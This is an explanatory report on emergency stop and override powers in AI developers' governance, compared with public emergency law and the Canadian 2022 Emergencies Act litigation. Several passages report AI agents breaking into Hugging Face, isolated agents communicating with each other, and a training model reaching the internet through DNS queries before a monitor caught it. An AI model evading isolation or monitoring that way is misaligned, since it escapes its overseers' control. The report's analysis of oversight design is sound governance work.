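# Emergency powers in the governance of AI developers: who may stop work or set rules aside, when, and under what review

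## What counts as an emergency power in an AI developer's rules?

An emergency power in an AI developer's rules lets its holder depart from normal procedure for a limited time, because waiting for that procedure would risk serious harm. Companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish rules about how they test a model for dangerous abilities and what protections they add before outsiders can use it. Most of these rules cover routine work, but a smaller part applies when something goes badly wrong and someone has to decide within minutes or hours whether to halt a model or skip a safety step that normally takes weeks.

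OpenAI has used such authority recently. The Russian-language outlet The Insider reports in *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* that the company suspended training of its most powerful models twice within three months in 2026, first after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

### The stages at which work can halt

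A model goes through roughly five stages on its way to the public:

- Pre-training: the model learns to predict text and other data from a very large fixed collection.
- Reinforcement learning: the model attempts tasks, often with software tools, and training reinforces the attempts that score well.
- Testing: staff and outside evaluators measure what the model can do and try to defeat its safeguards.
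- Internal deployment: the developer's own employees and systems use the model for real work.
- Public release: customers get access through an app, a programming interface or a download.

The stages overlap, and developers divide them differently. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) groups training and testing into a "research" stage, followed by internal and then external deployment, with a safety review before work moves to the next stage.

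A halt generally becomes harder the later it comes. A paused pre-training run can resume from its last saved copy. Once customers have built products on a model, withdrawing it breaks those products. If the developer has let people download the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), it cannot recall the copies. But danger can arise well before release. The July attack began during a test, and the September pause followed a training run in which a model gained limited access to the internet.

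### The layers of governance documents

The authority to halt work or set a rule aside usually comes from a document, and some documents are much more binding than others. For a company incorporated in Delaware, as many American developers are, the layers of documents are roughly as follows.

| Document | Who can change it | What holds the company to it |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation | Board and stockholders together, by a filing with the state | Corporate law, through the courts |
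| Bylaws | Stockholders, and the board where the certificate allows | Corporate law, through the courts |
| Committee charter | The board | The board's own authority and the directors' legal duties |
| Agreement with a regulator | Company and regulator together | The agreement's terms and the regulator's powers |
| Safety framework | Usually management, sometimes with board oversight | The company's own word, unless a statute adds to it |

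A higher layer overrides a lower one. If a safety framework gave the head of safety the final decision on halting a training run, the board could ordinarily still overrule her, unless the certificate or an agreement with a regulator protected her decision.

Much of the published detail about halting is in the bottom row. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve developers. Nine of the twelve contained conditions for halting deployment, and eight contained conditions for halting development. All twelve also provided for their own revision. OpenAI calls its main framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a "living document". An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes, and the chief executive or a designee decides whether to adopt them. By August 2026 the company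 was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

A safety framework can have legal force. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for their most advanced models. The company decides what its framework says, but the law requires the company to follow it until it is changed. OpenAI has responded by keeping two documents. It designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the California law, while its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond legal requirements, as OpenAI (2026) explained when it published the newer document in May. Material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework go to a board committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary for oversight, but they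 don't need outside approval. OpenAI publishes these changes, with its reasons, within 30 days.

This division leaves the status of OpenAI's emergency provisions unclear. The closest thing the company has published to an emergency clause is a "fast-track" for urgent risks in Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI designates a different document under California law, but that document refers readers to Appendix B for detail on deployment governance. It is debatable whether this reference makes the clause part of what OpenAI must legally comply with. The working procedures for incidents are in a third document, an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which OpenAI describes only in outline.

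General law also applies to AI developers, whatever their frameworks contain. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The complaint also alleges that the company's promises about safety and security are deceptive, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson objected that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If the deception claim succeeds, a court could compare a developer's conduct with its voluntary statements about when it will stop.

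### Five elements

Five elements define an emergency power. The trigger is the event or finding that permits or requires its use. The authority is the person or body that may act on the trigger. The scope is what they may do and to which systems. The duration is how long the measure lasts and what ends it. The review is a later check, preferably by someone other than the person who acted, on whether the use was justified.

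A clause can lack some of these and still work as an emergency power, but then whoever is in charge decides what it leaves out. OpenAI's fast-track clause, for instance, has a trigger (a rapidly developing risk of severe harm) and people to respond to it, but no stated duration and no review of its own.

In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, instead analyses any stop along four dimensions: what it is technically possible to interrupt, who has authority to interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts in the judgement. This makes clear two points that the five elements can obscure. Authority to stop something has no effect without a mechanism to carry out the order, and agreeing on the evidence needed does not settle who assesses it. The five elements list duration and review separately, and these matter more for a temporary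 power than for stopping in general. Perez also considers how stops end. Among forty AI governance instruments, he found only seven with binding requirements to stop, and none with a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

### Gates, delays and moratoria

A safety gate resembles an emergency power but is a routine check that a model must pass before the next stage, so stopping a model that fails is normal procedure. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a gate that would require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Many of the halting conditions that METR counted are probably best read as gates too, since they are commitments to stop if a dangerous capability turns up before the matching protections are ready, and scheduled testing is how developers would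 find that out.

Management needs no special authority to postpone a product launch because of cost, quality or a crowded calendar. The vocabulary can blur, though. OpenAI gives two examples, in a single sentence, of how it paces its work: pausing internal training, and holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Suspending a run after an unforeseen event is an emergency stop, but holding back a model that has yet to meet the standard for release looks much more like a gate.

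A moratorium suspends a whole kind of work with no fixed end. It is usually based on a judgement about where the technology is going, whereas an emergency stop responds to a particular event. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies appealed for an international capacity to pace automated AI development. Their appeal is closer to a moratorium than to an emergency stop, and Perez observes that proposals about pace don't settle how to stop a system already in operation. An emergency stop can become a moratorium if nobody has decided what would end it.

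### Stopping an activity and removing a restraint

A developer's rules can contain two opposite kinds of emergency power. An emergency stop halts a dangerous activity. A rule override removes a restraint so that an activity can proceed, as when an executive skips a required test or accepts a weaker safeguard than the framework prescribes. OpenAI's rules allow it, under certain conditions, to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them. This provision has the effect of an override, though it sets no time limit.

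Public emergency powers mostly resemble the override. A government that declares an emergency typically gains powers it otherwise lacks, such as detaining people without the usual process or ruling by decree. Constitutions and courts subject these powers to time limits, renewal votes and judicial review, largely because the government that declares the emergency also gains from it. Almost the same reasoning applies to a developer's override, since the executives who would waive a test are often the ones with a launch date to meet.

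Safeguards that suit a power to override safety rules can do harm when applied to a power to stop work. One such safeguard is a sunset, the date on which an emergency measure lapses unless someone renews it. When an override lapses, the safety rule applies again, but when a stop lapses, the dangerous run restarts, possibly before anyone has found out what went wrong. A stop therefore needs a resumption test, which sets out the evidence and approval required before work restarts, more than it needs an expiry date. Similarly, a high standard of proof guards against needless overrides, but applied to a stop it keeps the model running while staff gather proof. A person who halts an expensive run also seldom gains from doing so, so the risk that nobody will use the power is at least as serious a worry as the risk of abuse.

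Stops can still do harm. Perez notes that abruptly shutting down a process plant can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including the small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers who had been given one of them. Public law also provides for stops, such as the US aviation regulator's 2019 order grounding two Boeing 737 models. Orders like that are a closer precedent for halting a training run than a declared state of emergency is.

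### An invented case: 2 a.m.

In an invented case, a developer is training a model by reinforcement learning on computers that should have no internet connection. At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, a monitor (a second model that watches the first) reports that the model in training has exchanged data with an outside network. One engineer is on call. The manager responsible for the run is asleep, the head of safety is on a plane, and the company's documents contain nothing about emergencies.

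Something close to this happened in September 2026, when a monitor caught an OpenAI model that had contacted an outside chatbot during training, as The Insider reported. The model used DNS queries, the lookups that turn website names into network addresses.

The trigger may be the monitor's report or confirmation of that report. Monitors raise false alarms, and a stray lookup may be a configuration error. Without a rule, the engineer has to decide how much evidence is enough, and the model keeps running while she reads the logs. She also does not know whether she is allowed to stop the run or required to. OpenAI has since automated this decision, and work stops when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). After a decision to intervene, the company's Control Room system can cut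 off a research job's output within 35 seconds (Raj, *Stopped in 35 secs*, 2026). With automation, the engineer does not have to make the judgement, but some runs are stopped unnecessarily.

Her authority is harder to establish. She can end the job from her keyboard, but no document gives her the right to, and the run may be costing a great deal per hour. If she rings the manager and he tells her to wait until morning, it is unclear whether she may refuse, or whether the head of safety can overrule him on landing. Even people with a clear right to act may not use it. Perez recounts an accident at a station in Massachusetts in February 2026, when riders passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes and none of them pressed the marked stop button, which anyone may use. He died ten days later. Perez also cites research in which at least one bystander stepped in during nine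 out of ten public conflicts, so the case is unusual. Still, it suggests that when everyone has a power, someone may also need a duty to use it.

The engineer also has to decide whether to stop only the one job, every job that relies on the same isolation software, or also the earlier copies of the model that colleagues are using. Stopping one job is enough only if the fault is confined to it, and that assumption can fail badly. In the July incident, some 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. A hasty shutdown may also erase records that investigators will want, and the documents do not specify what she should save.

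By nine in the morning the run is off, and no document specifies what evidence is needed to resume it or who weighs that evidence. So the manager may restart it as soon as someone has patched the network, or it may sit idle for weeks because nobody wants to approve the restart.

Review could amount to a line in a log. The law may require a report to the authorities if the incident is serious enough, but that report would cover what the model did and need not examine whether the engineer acted well. If she had read the logs, decided it was a false alarm and let the run continue, a rule that requires review only when an emergency power is used would not cover her decision.

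In a variation of this case, the manager calls back at 3 a.m. and points out that the monitor has been wrong twice this month. He asks the engineer to switch it off until Monday so the run can finish, which is a request for a rule override. The missing provisions create different dangers here. Unless a document limits who may grant an override, the manager can waive the check on his own run to meet his deadline. The monitor may also still be off on Tuesday if no rule sets when the override ends, and it would then raise no alert if the model reached the network again.

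## How does public law define and limit a state of emergency?

A government that declares a state of emergency usually wants permission to suspend a protection temporarily because circumstances are unusual, as the manager in the invented case does at 3 a.m. States have had much longer than AI developers to work out the terms of that permission. An international treaty sets a minimum test for most states, and national constitutions and statutes add requirements the treaty omits, such as time limits and votes.

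### The Covenant's derogation test

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), which the United Nations adopted in 1966, commits more than 170 states to protect rights such as free expression, a fair trial and freedom from torture. Article 4 permits derogation, a lawful and temporary departure from some of these obligations during an emergency, and sets the conditions for it.

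The emergency must threaten "the life of the nation". The Covenant does not define this phrase, and governments have stretched its meaning. Legal experts drafted the American Association for the International Commission of Jurists' *Siracusa Principles* in 1984 in response to governments that used unwarranted declarations of emergency to repress their own people. As reproduced by the Carter Center, the Principles require an exceptional danger, actual or imminent, that affects the whole population and at least part of the territory. The danger must also threaten people's physical safety, the state's independence or territory, or the basic working of the institutions that protect rights. Read literally, this may be too demanding, since an earthquake that destroys one province does not obviously affect the whole population. The Principles are not binding, however. The Human Rights Committee,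 the expert body that monitors the Covenant, was less exact in its General Comment 29 of 2001, writing that not every disturbance or catastrophe qualifies.

The state must also proclaim the emergency officially, so it cannot break the rules first and claim an emergency later, and people learn that the law protecting them has changed.

Any measure may then go only as far as the situation "strictly" requires. The Committee applies this limit to how long a measure lasts, where it applies and what it does. A genuine emergency therefore does not justify everything a government does during it. A flood, for example, may justify evacuating a valley, but not closing newspapers in the capital. Article 4 also rules out measures that discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion, and measures that conflict with the state's other duties under international law.

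Even in an emergency, no state may suspend the right to life, the bans on torture and slavery, the ban on imprisoning people for failing to fulfil a contract, the ban on retroactive criminal punishment, the right to recognition as a person before the law, or freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Free expression, peaceful assembly and protection against arbitrary detention are not on this list, and governments often restrict them in emergencies. A developer that allows rule overrides could likewise list the tests that nobody may waive.

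Finally, the state must immediately notify the other parties to the Covenant, through the UN Secretary-General, of what it has suspended and why, and notify them again when the suspension ends. Compliance has been uneven. *ICCPR General Comment 5* (1981) says that Article 4 caused the Committee problems when it examined some states' reports. The Committee can criticise a state but cannot end an emergency. Article 4 also sets no maximum duration for an emergency and requires no legislative vote, so domestic law has to set those limits.

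### Four domestic designs

The table compares four domestic laws. The Canadian column covers a "public order emergency", the kind that Canada declared in 2022.

| | Canada: Emergencies Act 1988 | UK: Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Part 2 | South Africa: constitution, section 37 | US: National Emergencies Act 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Security threats so serious that they amount to a national emergency, which no other Canadian law can deal with effectively | An event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to security; an urgent need for new rules; existing law that may be too slow or too weak | War, invasion, insurrection, disorder, natural disaster or another emergency that threatens the life of the nation; a declaration necessary to restore peace and order | No definition |
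| Who declares | The cabinet, after consulting the affected provinces | No separate declaration: the monarch makes emergency regulations on ministers' advice, or a senior minister does if that would cause serious delay | The president, under an Act of Parliament | The president |
| First time limit | 30 days, or less if either House refuses to confirm | 30 days, but the regulations lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve | 21 days | One year |
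| Vote needed to extend | The cabinet extends for up to 30 days at a time; both Houses then vote, and either can end the extension by simple majority | No extension: ministers make new regulations, and both Houses vote again | A majority of all members of the National Assembly for the first extension, 60% for each later one; three months at most each time | None: the president publishes a notice |
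| Court or inquiry review | Courts, a joint parliamentary committee and a compulsory public inquiry | Courts, including under the Human Rights Act; no compulsory inquiry | Any competent court may rule on the declaration, its extensions and the measures | No special provision; courts hear challenges to particular measures but seldom question the declaration |

The Government of Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988) gives the most procedural detail of the four. The cabinet must believe "on reasonable grounds" that an emergency exists, and its proclamation must describe the emergency, the measures it expects to need and, if the effects are local, the area. The declaration takes effect the same day. Within seven sitting days, ministers must give each House of Parliament their reasons and a motion to confirm the declaration. If Parliament is not sitting, it must return. Even after Parliament confirms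 the declaration, ten senators or twenty members of the House of Commons can force a debate on revoking it. The debate must begin within three sitting days and end within ten hours in a vote, which needs a majority to revoke the declaration.

Before extending an emergency, the cabinet must review every order it has made and revoke those no longer necessary. It also cannot use an emergency order to change the Emergencies Act. The British statute contains a similar bar, which matters because British emergency regulations can otherwise do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. A developer's override clause would need the same protection, since an executive could otherwise use the clause to remove its limits.

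Canada's time limits on emergency declarations vary with the kind of emergency. A declaration lasts 90 days for a flood or an epidemic and 120 days for war, according to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Emergencies Act* (2022). Public order emergencies have the shortest limit in the Act, 30 days, which seems sensible because a government is most likely to act against its own critics in these emergencies.

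Governments may avoid a strict emergency clause by using other laws. During the COVID-19 pandemic, South Africa's government did not declare a state of emergency under section 37. It declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, which let a minister extend the measure month by month without a vote in the Assembly, and kept it in place for just over two years. British ministers also left the Civil Contingencies Act unused and relied on public-health law and a new Coronavirus Act. Both governments had plausible reasons for preferring laws better suited to disease. Still, time limits in an emergency clause constrain a government much less if another law grants similar powers on easier terms.

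### What happens if nobody votes

In South Africa, an emergency ends after 21 days unless the Assembly votes to extend it. Because the constitution requires a majority of all members, an absence has the same effect as a vote against the extension. In the United States, an emergency continues as long as the president publishes a notice each year, unless Congress manages to stop it.

Under the 1976 Act, the House and Senate could originally end an emergency with a concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each chamber and does not go to the president. The Supreme Court removed the legal basis for this in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). In that case, the House alone had voted to overrule the executive's decision to let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the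 president to sign or veto. A concurrent resolution skips the second step, so in 1985 Congress amended the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a president can keep an emergency in place with the support of just over a third of one chamber.

In 2019, Congress tried to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the southern border to pay for a wall. The House voted 245 to 182 to end it, and the Senate voted 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, well short of the 286 votes required, and the emergency continued. In South Africa, the same vote would have ended the emergency, because the government there needs a majority in favour to extend one.

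Congress can end an emergency. In 2023 it passed a resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency, and President Biden signed it. But that required the president's agreement, or at least his acquiescence. Otherwise an emergency can last for decades. Every president since Jimmy Carter has renewed the first emergency declared in response to the Iran hostage crisis, in November 1979.

The American law requires each chamber of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending an emergency, but before 2019 they rarely did. A duty to reconsider has little force if the emergency continues when nobody performs it. If a developer's board had to review a waived safety test every month, the waiver could likewise stay in force through a run of cancelled meetings. A sunset clause would prevent this by ending the waiver automatically on a set date.

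### Ackerman's rising majorities

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman proposed making a state of emergency progressively harder to renew. The president could act alone for only a week or two while Congress considered the matter. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for about two months. The next two months would require 60 per cent, the two after that 70 per cent, and every later extension 80 per cent. Ackerman called this a "supermajoritarian escalator". His precedent was South Africa's constitution, though its requirement stops rising at 60 per cent.

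Part of the argument is that fear leaves few legislators willing to vote against the executive just after an attack, so a simple majority is a weak check. As the shock fades, the rising threshold forces the government to win over its opponents. Because it will need their votes later, it has a reason to treat them fairly from the start. The escalator is also based on the assumption that most emergencies should end soon, so a government that expects a long one has to persuade nearly everyone that it is necessary.

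A minority could, however, end emergency powers that the country still needs. When renewal requires 80 per cent support, 21 of 100 senators could block it. An epidemic may be at its worst in the eighth month, when the threshold is already at its highest. The minority might also demand something unrelated in return for its votes. Ackerman considered these risks preferable to a permanent emergency. His position is easier to accept when ordinary law remains fairly effective without the special powers, as criminal law often does against terrorism, than when only the special powers prevent the harm. A government with 55 per cent support might also avoid the escalator by enacting similar powers as ordinary legislation.

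On a small board the steps become uneven. With seven directors, thresholds of 60 and 70 per cent both require five votes and 80 per cent requires six, so two directors could block the last extension. That is tolerable when the emergency measure waives a safety test, but not when it halts a training run, because two directors could then restart the run against the wishes of the other five.

### Canada's declaration of February 2022

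Canada has used its statute once. The Federal Court's *Amended Reasons for Judgment* (2024) gives a detailed chronology. In late January 2022, protesters against COVID-19 rules drove hundreds of vehicles, including many large trucks, into Ottawa. Others blocked crossings on the US border. The blockade of the busiest crossing, the Ambassador Bridge in Windsor, Ontario, affected more than $390 million in trade a day.

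By the time the cabinet acted, police had dealt with much of this under ordinary law. They cleared the bridge on 13 February with the help of a court injunction. Early the next day they carried out a regular search warrant at Coutts, Alberta, seizing 14 firearms and arresting 11 people. About 500 vehicles were still in central Ottawa.

The cabinet met on 13 February and left the final decision to the prime minister, Justin Trudeau. The country's most senior civil servant advised him in a memorandum that the evidence met the Act's criteria, but that this conclusion "may be vulnerable to challenge". The government declared a public order emergency on 14 February. The next day it issued regulations prohibiting certain assemblies and ordered banks to freeze the accounts of people involved. The banks froze about 257 accounts.

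From 17 to 21 February, police in Ottawa arrested 196 people and removed 115 vehicles. The House of Commons confirmed the declaration on 21 February, and the Senate began its debate the next day. The cabinet revoked the declaration on 23 February, before the Senate had voted, and the regulations and the order ended with it. The emergency had lasted nine of the 30 days that the Act allows.

### What each reviewer asked and found

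The House of Commons was the only reviewer to reach a decision while the emergency was in force. It had to decide whether the declaration should stand, and could do so on political grounds. After the revocation, Parliament set up the joint committee that the Act requires to review the government's use of its powers.

The Act also obliged the cabinet to order a public inquiry into what led to the declaration and how the government dealt with the emergency. The cabinet therefore chooses who will examine its conduct, though in this case it chose Paul Rouleau, a sitting appeal judge. After hearing 76 witnesses, including Trudeau and seven of his ministers, the Public Order Emergency Commission (2023) concluded that the cabinet had reasonable grounds to believe that a national emergency existed. Rouleau did not reach this conclusion easily, saying that he did not consider the factual basis "overwhelming"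 and that reasonable, informed people could disagree with him (CPAC, *The Commission's Report*, 2023). He also thought that Canada could have avoided the emergency if not for a series of policing failures and a failure by governments at all levels to rise above politics (CTV News, *Read the full transcript of Emergencies Act inquiry commissioner Paul Rouleau's statement*). Public Safety Canada's *Government of Canada Response to the Public Order Emergency Commission Recommendations* says more simply that the Commission found the decision "appropriate".

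Before the report appeared, the lawyer Adam Goldenberg argued that it was not Rouleau's job to decide whether the government was right to invoke the Act. The Act's wording gives this some support, because it directs the inquiry to circumstances and measures and does not mention legality. An inquiry's opinion on legality also does not bind a court.

Two civil-liberties groups and two protesters with frozen accounts asked the Federal Court to rule that the declaration was unlawful. The government argued that the case was moot because the emergency was over, but Justice Richard Mosley heard it anyway. As Torys' *Federal Court finds Emergencies Act orders exceed government's powers* (2024) explains, he held that the committee and the inquiry did not replace court review. Otherwise, a government could avoid a ruling on any short emergency by revoking the declaration before the hearing.

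Mosley found that the decision was neither reasonable nor within the powers that the Act grants. He wrote that the Act is a last resort, and that a cabinet cannot invoke it because it is convenient or might work better than other tools. Most provinces had coped using existing law, and only the authorities in Ottawa had failed to.

Mosley's reasoning on the security threshold is probably the most useful part for anyone drafting an emergency trigger. The Emergencies Act takes its definition of "threats to the security of Canada" from the statute that governs the Canadian Security Intelligence Service. The relevant part of that definition requires the threat or use of "serious violence" for a political, religious or ideological purpose. Mosley wrote that he would have found this threshold satisfied if Parliament had left the phrase undefined. The borrowed definition therefore changed the result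 on this point, although the declaration would still have failed because there was no national emergency.

The judge acknowledged that he had the benefit of hindsight. *Emergency! The Federal Court of Appeal and the Emergencies Act Decision* (2026), a legal newsletter's analysis, quotes him as saying that he had at first leaned towards upholding the decision to invoke the Emergencies Act, and that he might have agreed with it had he been at the cabinet table. The judgment in *Canadian Constitution Foundation v Attorney General of Canada* (2024) declared the decision unlawful and found two breaches of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, but awarded no costs.

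The government lost its appeal in January 2026, when the Federal Court of Appeal confirmed in *2026 FCA 6* that the declaration was unreasonable and beyond the government's legal authority. It also confirmed both Charter breaches. The regulations criminalised protest even by people who were not breaching the peace, and the economic order made banks disclose customers' property without a warrant.

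The appeal judges asked whether the cabinet had reasonably found reasonable grounds to believe a threat existed, not whether one had in fact existed. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), whose author assisted counsel for one of the challengers, quotes their reasons at length. The judges accepted that a cabinet deserves considerable deference when it chooses whether to use emergency powers, but not when it decides whether the legal conditions for using them exist. They read "serious violence" against people as requiring bodily harm. They also held that violence against property does not include economic disruption, since a government could then treat any blockade of a pipeline or railway as grounds for an emergency.

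The judges also counted the lack of a supporting threat assessment against the government. CSIS had assessed that the protests were not a threat to national security. The cabinet was free to disagree, but the judges thought the agency's view should have carried substantial weight. An official requested an alternative assessment on the day of the declaration, but the government went ahead before anyone produced one. An executive who overrules a developer's safety team could be in a similar position. Even if she turns out to be right, without a written record of the evidence against the team's view, a later reviewer has little reason to think she had grounds at the time.

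The inquiry and the courts applied the same words, "reasonable grounds", to largely the same history and reached opposite conclusions. Rouleau's doubts suggest that the case was close and that much depended on how strictly each reviewer read the definition and how much evidence each expected. The government had withheld many cabinet records from the litigants, and some of the evidence the courts eventually considered came from the inquiry. On appeal, the government argued that the courts should consider only what had been before the Governor in Council, the formal body that issues proclamations on the cabinet's advice. The judges called it a fiction that this body had decided separately, and they reviewed the cabinet's decision.

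CityNews' *Feds appealing use of Emergencies Act during 'Freedom Convoy' at Supreme Court* (2026) reported that the government, which had defended its measures as targeted, proportional and time-limited, asked the Supreme Court in March to hear the case. The Court agreed on 22 October 2026, according to its docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026), and will also consider cross-appeals from the two civil-liberties groups. It has not set a hearing date, and the last written arguments are due in May 2027, more than five years after the nine-day emergency ended.

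## What triggers a stop under developers' safety frameworks?

The ruling against Canada's government depended partly on how Parliament had defined a security threat. The wording of a trigger also matters in an AI developer's safety framework, because a clause may require a stop or allow one, and may cover only public release.

Three kinds of event can trigger a stop. A model may cross a capability threshold before adequate safeguards exist. An incident may be in progress, such as a model reaching a network it should not have access to. Or the safety process itself may have failed, for instance because nobody was monitoring a model that needed monitoring. The frameworks deal mostly with capability thresholds, although OpenAI's stops in July and September 2026 both followed incidents.

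### Capability thresholds at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. It sets two thresholds in each area. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

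OpenAI does not release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, but it may keep training the model under tighter security. For a Critical model, OpenAI must "halt further development", including training, until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Another passage requires the safeguards to be sufficient during development, so OpenAI cannot resume work just by writing a standard down. However, OpenAI decides what to specify, and nobody outside the company has to agree that the standard is high enough.

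The framework covers internal deployment less evenly. Before large-scale internal use of a model rated High for cybersecurity capability, OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment, the possibility that the model acts against its developer's intentions. For High biological capability, the framework requires security controls, and safeguards against misuse before external release, but sets no condition for internal use. For High self-improvement capability, it requires only security controls, even though a model that speeds up AI research would probably do much of that work inside the company.

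A halt for self-improvement could also come late. OpenAI classes a model as Critical in this area if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it has, for several months, cut the time needed for a generation's worth of progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024. OpenAI calls the second test a lagging indicator. If OpenAI noticed the danger only through that test, it would halt after months of development at five times the 2024 pace.

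Under OpenAI's framework, a stop depends on human judgment as well as test scores. Before deployment, automated tests check whether a model has passed warning levels that OpenAI set in advance. Staff compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, which may decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper research, such as trials by outside experts. The group then recommends safeguards to management, which it aims to keep as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Careful reviewers could therefore disagree about whether the same scores call for a stop. OpenAI also commits to testing a model during training only if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk at that stage, so a model that improves unexpectedly may cross a threshold unnoticed.

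### The first Critical model

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model. Being unable to rule out a capability is a much easier test to meet than proving that a model has it, and here the easier test favoured caution. OpenAI tightened its monitoring and security rules for Astra and paused work that did not yet comply, while some Astra training continued.

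On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first for any model. Such a rating does not rule out release. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which is designed to find and exploit security flaws and which OpenAI also rated Critical. This is consistent with the Preparedness Framework, which counts restricting access to trusted users as a safeguard. Even OpenAI's firmest halting clause therefore lets the company proceed once safeguards are in place.

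OpenAI also wrote in the framework, dated April 2025, that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. On 18 August, the company promised a revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but it appears not to have published one by late November. It set out its safeguards for Critical models in the September announcement instead. An announcement is probably easier to depart from than the framework, which has a procedure for changes.

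OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a weaker provision on training. It commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. If the risk is acceptable, the company may approve the model for continued development and internal use. This implies that a riskier model might not get approval, but the section on safety mitigations does not expressly require the company to halt training. This is despite the framework's lower bar for severe harm, which includes an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

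### Halting clauses at the other developers

METR's comparison gives the position of OpenAI and five other large developers in December 2025.

| Developer and framework | What counts as dangerous | Condition for halting deployment? | Condition for halting development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | High or Critical capability | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | A "Capability Threshold", such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes |
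| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | A "Critical Capability Level", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer reduces it | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Critical risk: the model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | Capability rated from low to critical on qualitative criteria | Yes | Yes |
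| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Numerical thresholds for malicious use and loss of control | Yes | No |

Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0, so its row no longer describes its current commitments. The other developers may also change their frameworks at any time.

The commitments marked "yes" in the table vary widely in strength. In one of the plainest clauses, Meta writes that "we will stop development" if it assesses a model as critical and cannot mitigate the risk. The clause is mandatory and covers training, though Meta judges whether both conditions hold. The word "uniquely" in the threshold also narrows the trigger. If a rival's model already enabled the same attack, Meta could argue that the threshold did not apply because its own model was not the unique cause.

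The framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sets numerical thresholds, which should make it easy to tell when a model has crossed one. But it introduces them as thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize", and they are of limited use if the company need not act on them. Microsoft's thresholds are descriptive, which leaves more room for dispute about whether a model has reached them. METR found that Microsoft's framework includes conditions for halting both deployment and development, but a duty to stop is hard to enforce if it is unclear when it applies.

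Some thresholds also depend on estimates that no test can produce directly. One Google DeepMind threshold covers a model that helps people with low to medium resources cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. To apply it, staff must estimate how many people would try to cause such harm and how many would succeed.

METR has no separate category for internal deployment, so a developer can have a condition for halting deployment that does not restrict its own staff. This gap matters more as developers give models more access to their internal systems. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage risks from internal use, but they still choose what would make them stop.

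### Incidents in progress

Developers need to decide faster in an incident than when a model reaches a capability threshold. OpenAI's incident plan covers reports from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press. Staff assess how serious a report is, and response teams then act to contain the incident "if necessary", so the plan permits a stop but doesn't require one.

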